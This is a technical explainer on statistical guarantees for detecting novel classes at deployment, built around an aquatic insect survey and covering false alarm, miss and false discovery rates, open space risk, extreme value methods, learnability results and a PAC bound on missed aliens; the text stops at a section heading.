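# Statistical guarantees for detecting novel classes at deployment

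## The problem and the errors a guarantee can limit

A classifier learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into a fixed list of classes. Once it is in use, some inputs will belong to none of those classes, such as a new disease on a chest X-ray or a new kind of vehicle in front of an automated car. An ordinary classifier gives such an input one of its existing labels, with no sign that the label is wrong. Novel class detection, also called open category detection or open-set recognition, is the task of raising an alarm instead. Most of the many published methods produce a score and leave the user to choose a cut-off by judgement. A smaller group comes with a proof that some error rate stays below a chosen limit as long as the data meet certain conditions. The value of such a proof depends on which error it limits and on whether the conditions hold where the classifier is used.

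Biologists judge the health of a stream partly by counting its insect species, because the mix of species reflects what pollutants the water has carried. They net specimens, photograph them in the laboratory and identify each one, which is slow work that suits a classifier. In *AI in Open Worlds*, Dietterich (2024) describes a classifier he helped to build. Entomologists collected 100 specimens from each of 54 taxa (species or other biological groupings), and the trained classifier was right about 90% of the time. But about 1,200 species of freshwater insect live in the United States, and about 76,000 worldwide. Any net will bring up insects from outside the 54 taxa, the classifier will assign each of them to one of the 54, and the counts will be wrong. Dietterich called the classifier "not usable" until someone dealt with this problem.

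An insect from one of the 54 taxa is a *nominal* input, and one from any other taxon is an *alien* input, or novelty.

### Scores, thresholds and samples

Most detectors compute an *anomaly score* for each input, which is higher when the input looks less like the nominal data. The detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold τ. In the survey, an alarm would send the specimen to a taxonomist.

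The scores of alien and nominal insects overlap, so no threshold τ separates them perfectly. *CUBE*, a 2026 paper on recognising insect species, attributes this to unknown species often sharing wing shape, texture and colour with known ones. Moving τ therefore reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. Lytle, Martínez-Muñoz and colleagues (2010), in *Automated processing and identification of benthic invertebrate samples*, trained a system on nine taxa of stonefly and then tested it on those and ten other common invertebrates. At the threshold where the two error rates were equal, each was 20% to 23%. When they made the threshold 5% stricter, the system removed 89.8% of the unknown images but also rejected 38.9% of the stoneflies.

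Setting τ would be routine if we had labelled examples of both known and novel classes. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, a 2026 paper on camera-based alarms, directly limits the share of fires missed, because pictures of fire are available for calibration. There is no such labelled set for unexpected insects.

People do have a *clean sample*, reference data known to contain only nominal inputs. In the stonefly project, two taxonomists independently identified every specimen, which makes the data about as clean as such data can be. From a clean sample one can learn how nominal insects score and set τ so that only 5% of them exceed it, but one can't learn how aliens score. Some methods therefore add a *mixed sample*, unlabelled data from actual use that contains both nominal and alien insects, such as this season's net contents. The share of aliens among the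 inputs is the *alien fraction*, α. If biologists can put an upper bound on α from experience, they can compare the two samples to estimate roughly how the aliens score.

### Independent draws, exchangeability and PAC

The proofs also need an assumption about how the data were generated. The simplest is that the draws are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every specimen comes from the same population and knowing one gives no information about the others.

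Data points are *exchangeable* when reordering them does not change their joint distribution F, so that F(z₁, …, zₙ) = F(z_σ(1), …, z_σ(n)) for every reordering σ. Independent draws from one population are always exchangeable, but other data can be too. Suppose a technician shakes a jar of 500 insects and takes them out one by one without putting any back. The draws depend on each other, since each mayfly removed leaves one fewer in the jar, but they are exchangeable because every order of removal is equally likely.

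The assumption is useful because it determines the probability of each rank. Suppose the same detector scores 999 nominal insects that were not used in training and one new nominal insect. If all 1,000 are exchangeable and no scores tie, the new insect is equally likely to have any rank, so its chance of landing in the top 50 is exactly 5%. A rule that raises an alarm on the top 50 therefore makes a false alarm on 5% of nominal insects, however good or bad the detector is. Conformal methods turn this rank into a p-value.

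The argument can fail when data are collected over time, with each measurement depending on earlier ones, or across space (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026, *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*). An insect survey collects data in both ways. Suppose the 999 reference insects were caught in September and the new one in May, when its species is at another stage of growth. The new insect's score may then be high for reasons unrelated to novelty. Such a change in the nominal inputs is called *drift*.

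A *PAC guarantee* ("probably approximately correct") contains two percentages that are easy to confuse. If a method limits the share of missed aliens to 5% with probability at least 95%, the 5% refers to aliens that turn up later, and the 95% refers to the samples used to choose the threshold. If a hundred survey teams each ran the method on their own samples, one would expect at least 95 of them to get a threshold that misses 5% or fewer. The other teams would have drawn unlucky samples without being able to tell. The probability is generally written as 1−δ, so here δ is 0.05.

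Some guarantees are weaker than this and hold only on average over the samples. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) stresses this difference, which the rank argument above also shows. Suppose a team cuts the reference set from 999 insects to 99 and raises an alarm when the new insect is among the top 5 of 100. Averaged over all such teams, the false alarm rate is still 5%. But each team has its own reference set and threshold, so the rates vary between teams, with a standard deviation of about two percentage points. Roughly one team in forty has a rate above 10%. A team that plans to use one reference set for years will care about its own rate rather than the average.

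### Three error rates

The *miss rate* is the share of alien inputs that raise no alarm. The *recall*, or alien detection rate, is one minus the miss rate. The *false alarm rate* is the share of nominal inputs that raise an alarm.

The *false discovery rate* (FDR) is the expected share of alarms that are false, so its denominator is the number of alarms. Below, f is the limit a user chooses for it. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) introduced the FDR for scientists who test many hypotheses at once. "Expected" means an average over repetitions, so the share of false alarms in a single batch can exceed f. If a batch contains no aliens, every alarm is false, and the FDR is the chance of raising any alarm.

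For example, if a survey collects 10,000 insects in a season and 100 are alien, α is 1%. A detector that misses 5% of the aliens and raises false alarms on 5% of the nominal insects will flag 95 aliens and 495 of the 9,900 nominal insects. The taxonomist then receives 590 specimens, 84% of which belong to species the classifier was trained on.

Both error rates are only 5%, but most of the alarms are false because aliens are so rare. With 1,000 aliens among the 10,000 insects, the same detector would produce 950 true alarms and 450 false ones, so only 32% of the alarms would be false. With 100 aliens, getting that share down to 5% while still catching 95 of them would allow only 5 false alarms among 9,900 nominal insects. That is a false alarm rate of 0.05%, a hundredth of the original. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same argument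 about software that detects break-ins to computer systems, concluding that the false alarm rate was the limiting factor and that the required rate was perhaps unattainably low.

The errors come apart in other directions as well. Here are the same 10,000 insects under the detector above and three cruder ones:

| Rule for raising an alarm | Aliens caught | False alarms | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Share of alarms that are false |
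|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The detector above | 95 | 495 | 5% | 5% | 84% |
| Every insect | 100 | 9,900 | 0% | 100% | 99% |
| 5% of insects, picked at random | 5 | 495 | 95% | 5% | 99% |
| The ten strangest insects, all of them alien | 10 | 0 | 90% | 0% | 0% |

Each crude rule keeps at least one error rate at 5% or less while another reaches 90% or more. A reader who knows only that a detector "limits errors to 5%" cannot tell which row describes it.

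Real detectors show the same thing less starkly. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2022), in *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories*, set thresholds with a target recall of 95% on six standard data sets, treating some classes as aliens. The false alarm rate ranged from 0.06% to 85.05%, depending on the data set and the alien fraction. They also point out that a user cannot always have both errors low. If the scores of aliens and nominal inputs overlap too much, no threshold can achieve this, with or without a proof.

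### Which error each family of methods limits

A method therefore has to choose which error to limit. Liu and colleagues chose misses, with the insect survey in mind. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (2018), the first version of their work, describes a scenario in which a scientist examines every alarm. The aim is to raise an alarm on, say, 95% of the alien insects while wasting as little of the scientist's time as possible. Methods in this family use a mixed sample and give a PAC limit on the miss rate, provided that the user has a valid upper bound on α. The limit holds however poor the detector is, but a poor detector needs a very low threshold to meet it, which leaves the scientist with more false alarms to examine.

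Conformal methods limit false alarms instead, and they need only a clean sample. Applied to one insect at a time, they cap the false alarm rate. With a further step that considers a whole batch of p-values together, they cap the FDR at f. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization*, a 2026 paper in this family, aims to find as many true novelties as possible while controlling the FDR. That may still be very few, because the guarantee does not limit the miss rate, which can be 90%, as in the last row of the table. How many aliens the method finds depends on the quality of the detector.

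Stream monitors handle inputs that arrive one after another, without end. A test that allows 5% false alarms per insect will raise about 500 false alarms over 10,000 nominal insects. A monitor instead limits the chance of *ever* raising one. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains the mechanism as a bet. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets, input by input, that the stream is not exchangeable. If it is exchangeable, she cannot expect to gain, and the chance that her money ever reaches c units is at most 1/c. An alarm set at c = 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever going off falsely, however long the survey runs.

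That limit is strong, but it applies to an alarm that the stream has changed. The alarm doesn't identify which insect is new, and ordinary drift can set it off when no new species is present. The limit also holds only if the scores are exchangeable before any change. *The Premise Is the Problem*, a 2026 paper on such monitors, examines how far that assumption can be relied on when the monitored system keeps learning and produces the scores itself.

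### Proofs, experiments and field records

A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, including rivers and detectors nobody has tried, but it cannot establish that a particular river meets them. Prinster and colleagues argue that unforeseen conditions can make it impossible to guarantee reliability for every situation in advance.

Controlled experiments provide some of the missing information. Researchers take labelled data, leave certain classes out of the training set, and count how many members of those classes the detector catches. Because they know every true label, they can measure all three error rates. They can also deliberately violate an assumption and measure how much the results worsen. However, the researchers choose the novel classes themselves, usually from a clean data set that already contains them, so these classes may not resemble those that appear at deployment.

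The miss rate is hard to estimate from field records. A taxonomist who checks every alarm learns what share of the alarms is false. But an alien that raised no alarm is counted under the wrong name, and finding it requires identifying the whole catch again by hand. A few programmes do identify everything by hand. For *AquaMonitor*, Impiö, Rehsen and colleagues (2025) photographed specimens from Finland's routine freshwater monitoring after experts had identified each one under a microscope. They used the 2021 data for training and the 2022 data for testing. The test set held 85 classes that also occurred in 2021 and 24 that did not.

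## Theorems that use training data alone

Before a classifier is deployed, its designers have only labelled training data. For the insect survey, that means photographs of its 54 taxa and no catch from any new river. Some researchers have used such data to limit how far an input can be from the known classes and still be accepted. Others have proved that, without further assumptions, no method can learn to detect novel classes from examples of known classes alone.

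### Open space risk

A classifier turns each photograph into a list of numbers, its features, so every specimen becomes a point in a space with one dimension per feature. Ordinary classifiers divide all of this space among their classes. A linear support vector machine (SVM), for example, separates mayflies from other insects with a flat plane. It classifies every point on the mayfly side as a mayfly, even one a thousand times farther out than any mayfly in the training set.

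Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, proposed a measure of this fault, and Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, restated it more precisely. Take a large ball S that contains all the training examples, and remove a small ball around each one. What remains is *open space*, O. Let g(x) be 1 where the classifier accepts x as a mayfly and 0 elsewhere. The open space risk is

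R(g) = ∫_O g(x) dx / ∫_S g(x) dx,

which is the share of the accepted volume that lies far from every known example. Scheirer and colleagues define open set recognition as the search for a g that minimises this risk plus a multiple of the error on the training data.

For the linear SVM the risk is close to its maximum. Suppose there are two features, the training data fill a circle of radius 1, and S has radius 10. The risk is then about 1 − (1/10)², or 99%, and it approaches 100% as S grows.

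Their remedy, the 1-vs-Set machine, trains an ordinary linear SVM and adds a second plane, parallel to the first, at the highest-scoring training mayfly. It accepts only points between the two planes. An optimiser then shifts both planes, one training example at a time, to minimise the sum of w + 1/w, the training error, and two terms that let the user weight the space next to each plane. Here w is the distance between the planes divided by the width of the band that the training mayflies occupy. Since w + 1/w is smallest at w = 1, the distance between the planes ends up close to the width of that band unless the other terms shift it.

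The open space risk of such a band also tends to 100% under the definition, which compares accepted open space with all accepted space. The band extends infinitely in every direction parallel to the planes, so almost all of it is open space. Scheirer and colleagues treat the risk as zero because the band's volume is a vanishing share of a very large ball, but that compares the band with the whole ball instead of with the accepted space.

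Even a correct limit on open space risk does not limit the miss rate, because the risk measures volume and the miss rate depends on where aliens fall. Suppose S has a volume of 1,000 units and the small balls around the training mayflies take up 10. One classifier accepts exactly those 10 units, so its risk is 0. Another accepts 5 of them and 5 units elsewhere in S, so its risk is 50%. If aliens fell evenly over S, both would miss 1% of them. But if they were unknown mayfly species that all fell inside the small balls, the classifier with zero risk would miss every one.

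Scheirer, Jain and Boult, in *Probability Models for Open Set Recognition* (2014), introduced models in which the probability of belonging to a class decreases as a point moves away from the known data. Bendale and Boult prove that a high enough threshold on a sum of such functions reduces open space risk to any chosen level, including zero. They warn that a classifier with that threshold may have "minimal or no generalization ability", meaning it may reject new mayflies of the species it was trained on.

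### Fitting the tail

Someone still has to decide how far a specimen must be from a known class to count as novel. The right distance depends on the most unusual members of the class, and 100 specimens include only a handful of those. Extreme value theory offers a formula for estimating the rest.

Its main theorem concerns the largest of n independent draws from one distribution. If that maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled, has a limiting distribution as n grows, the limit belongs to one of three families, called Gumbel, Fréchet and reversed Weibull. A companion theorem covers all draws Z above a high level u. For large u, the excess approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

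P(Z − u > y | Z > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp(−y/σ), a positive ξ gives a heavier tail, and a negative ξ gives the values an upper limit.

*The Three Extreme Value Distributions* (2020) explains that the Weibull family applies when values have a finite bound and the probability of falling within a small gap of that bound shrinks as a power of the gap. Distances cannot be negative, so the Weibull family is a natural candidate for modeling the smallest of many distances. Using it for the largest distances requires some other reason to expect an upper bound.

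For example, suppose a team measures how far 1,000 mayflies lie from the centre of their class. Fifty of them lie beyond u, by 2 units on average, and the fit gives ξ = 0. The estimated share of mayflies beyond u + y is then 0.05·exp(−y/2), which falls to 0.1% at y = 7.8. A threshold at u + 7.8 therefore has an estimated false alarm rate of 0.1%, which would be hard to estimate directly from 1,000 distances. The estimate depends on how well the fitted curve matches the true tail, and the calculation uses no information about aliens.

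The Weibull-calibrated SVM, from the same 2014 paper, applies this idea to SVM scores. A one-class SVM trained only on mayflies first rejects points far from all of them. A binary SVM then scores the remaining points. One Weibull curve, fitted to the scores of the mayflies nearest the boundary, estimates the probability that the input is a mayfly. A second, fitted to the scores of the nearest non-mayflies, estimates the probability that the input is not one of them. The method multiplies the two probabilities and rejects the input if the product is too small.

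Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, built OpenMax for neural networks. The last layer of a network gives each class a number, its activation, and a function called softmax turns these into probabilities that add up to 1 over the known classes, so nothing is left over for an unknown class. OpenMax first averages the activations of the correctly classified training images of each class. It measures how far each of those images lies from its class average and fits a Weibull curve to the 20 largest distances. For a new input at distance d, the fitted curve gives

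W(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − t)/λ)^κ),

where t, λ and κ are the shift, scale and shape of the fit. W(d) rises from 0 to 1 as the input moves away from the class. OpenMax then takes the ten classes with the highest activations and moves part of each one's activation to an extra class called "unknown". The part moved is W(d) times a weight that is smaller for lower-ranked classes. If the top class has an activation of 10, a weight of 0.9 and W(d) = 0.8, it keeps 2.8 and 7.2 goes to "unknown". Softmax runs on the revised numbers, and the input is rejected if "unknown" wins or if the winner's probability is below a cut-off.

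Bendale and Boult prove that a threshold on OpenMax's "unknown" probability limits open space risk in the space of activations, but again this does not bound the miss rate. This matters in practice because they found that OpenMax failed on some new classes close to a training class, and they do not expect it to reject fine-grained variants of known classes. Most unknown insects in a survey would be such variants. OpenMax also needs more than training data, since Bendale and Boult tune its settings on images from outside the known classes. They add that no experiment can optimise the threshold over all possible unknowns.

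The Extreme Value Machine fits a curve around every training specimen rather than every class. For a specimen xᵢ, Rudd, Jain and colleagues (2015), in *The Extreme Value Machine*, take half the distance to each of the nearest specimens of *other* classes, which is where a boundary between the two would lie. They fit a Weibull distribution to these half-distances. The probability that a new input x belongs with xᵢ is then

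Ψᵢ(x) = exp(−(‖xᵢ − x‖/λᵢ)^κᵢ).

With λᵢ = 4 and κᵢ = 2, this value is 78% at distance 2 and 11% at distance 6. Each class's score is the highest value among its specimens, and x is "unknown" if no class's score reaches a cut-off.

Rudd and colleagues prove that, given a continuous distribution, the smallest half-distances between known classes converge to a Weibull distribution as the number of specimens grows. The 78% is the estimated probability that x lies on the near side of a boundary with the *known* neighbours of xᵢ, not the probability that x is nominal.

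### Objections to the tail fits

Vignotto and Engelke (2018), in *Extreme Value Theory for Open Set Classification*, object mainly to using known classes as a guide to unknown ones. Suppose the training set has several stonefly taxa close together and one water beetle far away. The beetles have large half-distances, so the machine accepts a wide region around them, including a new beetle species that is closer to the known beetle than the stoneflies are. We cannot infer where the next beetle species will be from the distance between stoneflies and beetles.

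They simulated this in two dimensions with three known classes and one unknown class, which was well separated from the others but relatively near one of them. They measured the AUC, the chance that a random point from the unknown class gets a higher anomaly score than a random point from the known classes. The Extreme Value Machine reached 0.853, and their own two methods reached 0.997 and 0.999. They call the task rather simple.

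Vignotto and Engelke also dispute the fit itself. Rudd and colleagues place the end point of the half-distances at zero, which is right only if the classes touch, because a gap between two classes makes the smallest possible half-distance positive. A fit to the most extreme values of a single sample should also use the generalised Pareto distribution rather than the limit distribution for maxima. Rudd and colleagues choose the cut-off by leaving out some known classes and treating them as unknown, which Vignotto and Engelke consider misleading for the same reason as before.

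Their alternative uses the distances from the new input x to all training data. If x lies where nominal data occur, the number of neighbours within a small radius ρ grows like ρᵖ, where p is the number of features, and the estimated shape ξ of the tail tends to −1/p. If x has an empty zone around it, the estimate tends to 0. The method rejects x if the estimate is too close to 0 or if the neighbours are too sparse. It sets both thresholds by treating each training example in turn as new and allowing at most, say, 5% of them to raise an alarm. The method therefore has an explicit target for false alarms, which becomes exact as the training set grows. It has no target for misses, and an alien that falls among the nominal data passes the shape test just as a nominal input does.

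*Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPADE, a recent method of this kind. OOD, or "out-of-distribution", is the usual term for inputs unlike the training data. SPADE measures how far each training example lies from its k-th nearest neighbour in the same class and fits a generalised Pareto tail to the large distances. It rejects a new input if the input's distance to the predicted class is too extreme under that fit. The paper defines an OOD input as one that is extreme under the fitted models of all classes, so the guarantee against such inputs holds largely by definition. Under this definition, an unknown mayfly close to a known one isn't OOD.

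SPADE's main theorem concerns adversarial inputs, which an attacker makes by slightly altering a training image so that the classifier mislabels it. With a chosen probability, either SPADE rejects the altered image or the alteration is larger than a certain bound. The bound is useful only when it is positive, which requires the known classes to be far enough apart.

### Whether detection can be learned at all

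None of these methods has a proved limit on missed aliens. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, asked whether this is a weakness of the methods or of the problem. In their setting a learner sees n nominal examples and outputs a classifier h. If R_in is the error rate on nominal inputs and R_out the miss rate, the overall risk at alien fraction α is

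R(h) = (1 − α)·R_in(h) + α·R_out(h).

The problem is *learnable* if a single algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best classifier in its family as n grows, for every α and every pair of nominal and alien distributions under consideration.

They prove that this requires

min R(h) = (1 − α)·min R_in(h) + α·min R_out(h)

for every such pair and every α, where each minimum runs over all classifiers in the family. The minima on the right may come from different classifiers. With one nominal class, a classifier that never raises an alarm has R_in = 0, and one that always does has R_out = 0. If the family contains both, the right side is zero, and the condition demands a single classifier that makes no errors of either kind.

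When nominal and alien classes overlap, no learner can guarantee near-optimal risk from training data alone. Suppose nominal insects are evenly spread between 4 and 8 mm in length, aliens are evenly spread between 6 and 10 mm, and length is the only feature. A sensible rule raises an alarm above 8 mm, none below 6 mm, and flags some share s of the insects in between. Its false alarm rate is s/2 and its miss rate is (1 − s)/2. If aliens make up a share α = 10% of the insects at deployment, the best choice is s = 0, and if α = 90%, it is s = 1. The best choice has a risk of 5% in both cases. But the training set contains no aliens, so it looks the same in both cases, however many nominal insects it has. A learner that picks s = ½ has a risk of 25% either way, and one that picks s = 0 or s = 1 has a risk of 45% if it picks wrongly.

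Fang and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can learn detection over *all* pairs of distributions unless its family of classifiers is trivial. They prove a similar result for AUC, which does not depend on α. The obstacle for AUC is that aliens might be 2 to 6 mm long instead of 6 to 10, and a ranking that puts long insects first would then be backwards.

Detection can also fail when the nominal and alien distributions have disjoint *supports* (the regions where their data can occur). Suppose the aliens all fall in a tiny gap in the nominal range. If 1,000 nominal insects are spread over 10 mm, neighbouring lengths are about 0.01 mm apart, so a gap of 0.0001 mm cannot be detected from the sample. A rule that accepts everything between neighbours misses every alien, but accepting only lengths already seen would flag nearly every nominal insect.

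Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable for disjoint supports when the family has finite *VC dimension*, meaning that there is a largest number of points it can label in every possible way. The proof also requires two mild conditions on the family. Neural networks of a fixed size generally have finite VC dimension. For fully connected networks, they show that detection is learnable over disjoint supports for some network size if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs meet that condition in principle. But a learner could then succeed by accepting only photographs it has seen before, once it has seen nearly all possible ones, so the result gives no usable sample size.

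### Conditions that restore positive results

Fang and colleagues also give conditions under which detection is learnable. If the feature space is bounded and the method need only handle finitely many nominal distributions, detection is learnable exactly when, for each nominal distribution, a single classifier is nearly the best both on nominal inputs and on every alien distribution that may come with it.

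Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, distinguish two meanings of "learnable". Detection is *uniformly* learnable if one sample size, fixed in advance, is enough for every pair of distributions. It is *non-uniformly* learnable if the learner always eventually stops with a good classifier, though how long that takes may depend on the distributions. They assume α is known, but prove that the assumption makes no difference when an error-free classifier exists.

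Even non-uniform learning fails if the only assumption is that the known and novel classes have disjoint supports, because the learner can never rule out a narrower gap between them. Garov and Chaudhuri show that no rule can keep its expected risk below α(1 − α) in all such cases. At α = 10%, this bound is 9%, only slightly below the 10% risk of a classifier that never raises an alarm. Their proof also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that finite VC dimension is enough when a perfect classifier exists.

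Stronger assumptions change the answer:

| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | No | No |
| Supports more than a known distance r apart | Yes | Yes, if the nominal support has a known maximum width |
| Disjoint supports, and a smooth (Hölder continuous) nominal or alien density | Yes | Yes, if the nominal support has a known maximum width |
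| Disjoint supports and a convex nominal support, two or more features | No | No |
| The same, and a nominal distribution with a density | Yes | No, even with a known maximum width |

When the supports are far apart, the method accepts any input within r of a training example and raises an alarm for everything else. No alien can be that close to a training example, so the miss rate is zero for any sample size, and more data only reduce false alarms.

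In the length example, suppose r is 0.1 mm and nominal lengths span 10 mm, which divides into 100 cells of 0.1 mm. A nominal insect can raise a false alarm only if its cell contains no training example. For a cell with probability q, the chance that a new nominal insect falls in it and none of the n training insects do is q(1 − q)ⁿ, which is at most about 1/(2.718·n). Summed over 100 cells, with 1,000 training insects, the expected false alarm rate is at most 3.7%, whatever the nominal distribution. But with ten features that each span 10 mm, there would be more than 10²⁰ cells, and the bound would be useless for any real training set.

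A density p is Hölder continuous if |p(x) − p(y)| ≤ C·‖x − y‖^γ for known constants C and γ, which means it cannot change too abruptly. If the alien density is smooth in this sense and is zero wherever nominal data occur, it is at most C·ρ^γ within a distance ρ of a nominal insect. Few aliens then fall close to the nominal data, so the learner can again accept small balls around the training examples. If the nominal density is smooth instead, the learner estimates it and accepts the regions where it is clearly above zero.

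A convex support contains every point between any two of its points, so the learner can safely accept everything between its training examples. This works only if the nominal data do not concentrate on the edge of the region, which explains the last two rows of the table. The convexity assumption also fits a survey poorly, since 54 taxa in separate clusters do not form a convex region.

Every row of the table assumes disjoint supports and a nominal distribution that does not drift. A training set cannot confirm that the supports are disjoint, or reveal r, because both depend on the aliens. *CUBE* describes unknown insect species that resemble known ones, which gives some reason to doubt that their supports are disjoint. Fang and colleagues note that some tasks in which the new classes closely resemble the old ones may involve overlap and so may not be learnable, and they leave a theory of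 such tasks as an open question.

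## Theorems that limit missed aliens with a mixed deployment sample

In the earlier length example, nominal insects were between 4 and 8 mm long, and training data could not show whether the aliens were 6 to 10 mm or 2 to 6 mm. One season's unlabeled catch would show which. If 10% of the catch is alien and the aliens are the longer ones, about 5% of the insects will measure more than 8 mm, which no nominal insect does. By comparing the catch with the clean sample, a team can estimate what share of the aliens a given threshold would miss.

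Liu and colleagues' limit on the miss rate applies to an algorithm based on this comparison. The algorithm needs a value for α and a detector that scores both samples, and it allows nominal and alien inputs to overlap.

### Estimating how the aliens score

Let F_0(x) be the share of nominal inputs that score x or lower, and let F_a(x) and F_m(x) be the same shares for aliens and for mixed inputs. An alien that scores no higher than the threshold τ raises no alarm, so F_a(τ) is the miss rate. The false alarm rate is 1 − F_0(τ). Since a mixed input is alien with probability α,

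F_m(x) = (1 − α)·F_0(x) + α·F_a(x).

Solving for the alien curve gives

F_a(x) = [F_m(x) − (1 − α)·F_0(x)] / α.

The two samples give estimates of both curves on the right. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Score every input in both samples.
2. For each score x that occurs, count the share of clean inputs at or below x, F̂_0(x), and the share of mixed inputs at or below x, F̂_m(x).
3. Put these shares into the formula to get an estimated alien curve, F̂_a(x).
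4. Choose the largest x at which F̂_a(x) is at most q, a number the user sets.

The largest such x gives the fewest false alarms.

Suppose the score is the insect's length, α is 10%, and each sample has 10,000 insects. Of the clean insects, 55% are 6.2 mm or shorter. The mixed sample should contain about 9,000 nominal insects, so about 4,950 of them should be that short. If the team counts 5,000 short insects, the other 50 are probably aliens. That is 5% of the roughly 1,000 aliens in the sample, so with q = 5% the threshold is 6.2 mm. This threshold falsely flags 45% of nominal insects because the two groups overlap so much.

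The 50 is a small difference between two large numbers, 5,000 and 4,950. Chance shifts the count of 5,000 by about 50 either way and the estimate of 4,950 by about 45, so the estimated miss rate of 5% has a standard deviation of nearly 7 percentage points. Errors this large can make F̂_a go below zero or fall as x increases, which the true curve never does. Liu and colleagues tried replacing F̂_a with the closest curve that never falls and stays between 0 and 1, but this did not improve the results.

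### Theorem 1 and its proof

Theorem 1 gives a sample size that makes the error small enough. Let both samples contain n independent draws. If

n > ½ · ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) · (1/ε)² · ((2 − α)/α)²,

then with probability at least 1 − δ the algorithm returns a threshold with a miss rate of at most η = q + ε. Here ε is the margin for sampling error. (The paper at one point calls η the target detection rate, but this is a slip, since the theorem promises a detection rate of 1 − η.)

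The proof uses an inequality that the statistician Pascal Massart published in 1990. For n independent draws from one distribution with curve F,

P(|F̂(x) − F(x)| > t for some x) ≤ 2·exp(−2nt²).

With 10,000 draws, for example, the estimated curve has about a 97.5% chance of being within 1.5 percentage points of the true one at every score.

Subtracting the true formula for F_a from the estimated one gives

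F̂_a(x) − F_a(x) = (1/α)·(F̂_m(x) − F_m(x)) − ((1 − α)/α)·(F̂_0(x) − F_0(x)).

If both estimated curves are within t of the true curves, the error in F̂_a is at most ((2 − α)/α)·t, which equals ε when t = αε/(2 − α). Because the samples are independent, both curves are this close with probability 1 − δ if each is with probability √(1 − δ). Setting 2·exp(−2nt²) equal to 1 − √(1 − δ) and solving for n gives the theorem's formula. The chosen threshold τ then satisfies F_a(τ) ≤ F̂_a(τ) + ε ≤ q + ε.

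The bound has to hold at every score because the algorithm picks its threshold after seeing the data. It tends to pick a threshold where F̂_a is too low by chance, so a bound for one threshold fixed in advance would not apply.

### How much data the theorem requires

The factor (2 − α)/α determines most of the sample size. It is the factor by which the formula magnifies errors in the two measured curves. For ε = δ = 0.05:

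| Alien fraction α | Magnification of errors | Required size of each sample | Aliens in the mixed sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 7,900 | 3,900 |
| 10% | 19 | 315,000 | 32,000 |
| 5% | 39 | 1.3 million | 66,000 |
| 1% | 199 | 35 million | 350,000 |

A survey that collects 10,000 insects a season, 1% of them alien, would need about 3,500 seasons to fill the mixed sample, as well as 35 million clean insects. The 54 taxa with 100 specimens each provide 5,400 clean insects. With a mixed sample of the same size and α = 10%, the smallest possible ε is 38%, so the team could not promise to miss fewer than 38% of the aliens.

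The user can divide η between q and ε. Suppose the target η is 10% and α is 10%. With q = 5% and ε = 5%, each sample needs 315,000 insects. With q = 8% and ε = 2%, each needs about 2 million, but the threshold in the length example rises from 6.2 to 6.32 mm and the false alarm rate falls from 45% to 42%. Liu and colleagues note that the best split depends on the shapes of F_0 and F_a, which a team can estimate from its samples.

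Corollary 1 in the 2022 paper adds an upper bound on the false alarm rate that a team can compute before deployment. With about 16% more data, the guarantee on missed aliens and this bound both hold with the same overall confidence. The bound is 1 − F̂_0(τ) + √(ln(4/δ)/(2n)), and at α = 10% its last term is about a quarter of a percentage point.

### Why the bound is loose

These sample sizes are larger than the method needs. One reason is that the proof bounds errors in both directions, although only an F̂_m that is too low or an F̂_0 that is too high can lead to extra misses. A one-sided version of Massart's inequality has no factor of 2 in front of the exponential. *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality* (Reeve, 2024) proves it for every failure probability. Using it would reduce each sample size in the table by 16%.

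A larger saving is possible because Massart's inequality allows the same error at every score, even though an estimated curve is more accurate where the true curve is near 0 or 1. Bartl and Mendelson (2023), in *On a variance dependent Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality*, prove that the error at x is roughly proportional to √(F(x)(1 − F(x))), simultaneously for all scores outside the extreme tails. They leave the constants unspecified, but Reeve gives a similar bound with explicit constants.

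This matters most when aliens are rare and the detector is good. At the chosen threshold, F_0 is then almost 1 and F_m is close to 1 − α, so F_m(1 − F_m) is about α. The error in F̂_a is about √(α/n)/α, or 1/√(αn), so the required n grows like 1/α instead of 1/α². For α = 1%, a perfect detector and a single threshold fixed in advance, a rough calculation gives about 100,000 mixed insects, while Theorem 1 requires 35 million. A poor detector gains much less because its threshold lies where F_0 is well below 1.

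### Dividing a fixed budget between the samples

Clean and mixed samples need not be the same size. For n_0 clean and n_m mixed inputs, with failure probabilities δ_0 and δ_m that add up to δ, the proof gives

ε = (1/α)·√(ln(2/δ_m)/(2n_m)) + ((1 − α)/α)·√(ln(2/δ_0)/(2n_0)).

Liu and colleagues (the same 2022 paper) minimise this for a fixed total sample size. With δ split equally, the best share for the mixed sample is 1/(1 + (1 − α)^(2/3)), which is 52% at α = 10%, 61% at α = 50% and 82% at α = 90%. An equal split is therefore close to the best one when aliens are rare, but at α = 90% the best split needs about a quarter less data.

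The calculation assumes that every input takes the same effort to obtain, but in an insect survey, experts must identify every clean specimen, while a mixed one needs only a photograph. The formula also limits how far mixed data can replace clean data. At α = 10% and ε = δ = 0.05, it requires about 60,000 clean insects even with an unlimited mixed sample.

### When the user knows only an upper bound on the alien fraction

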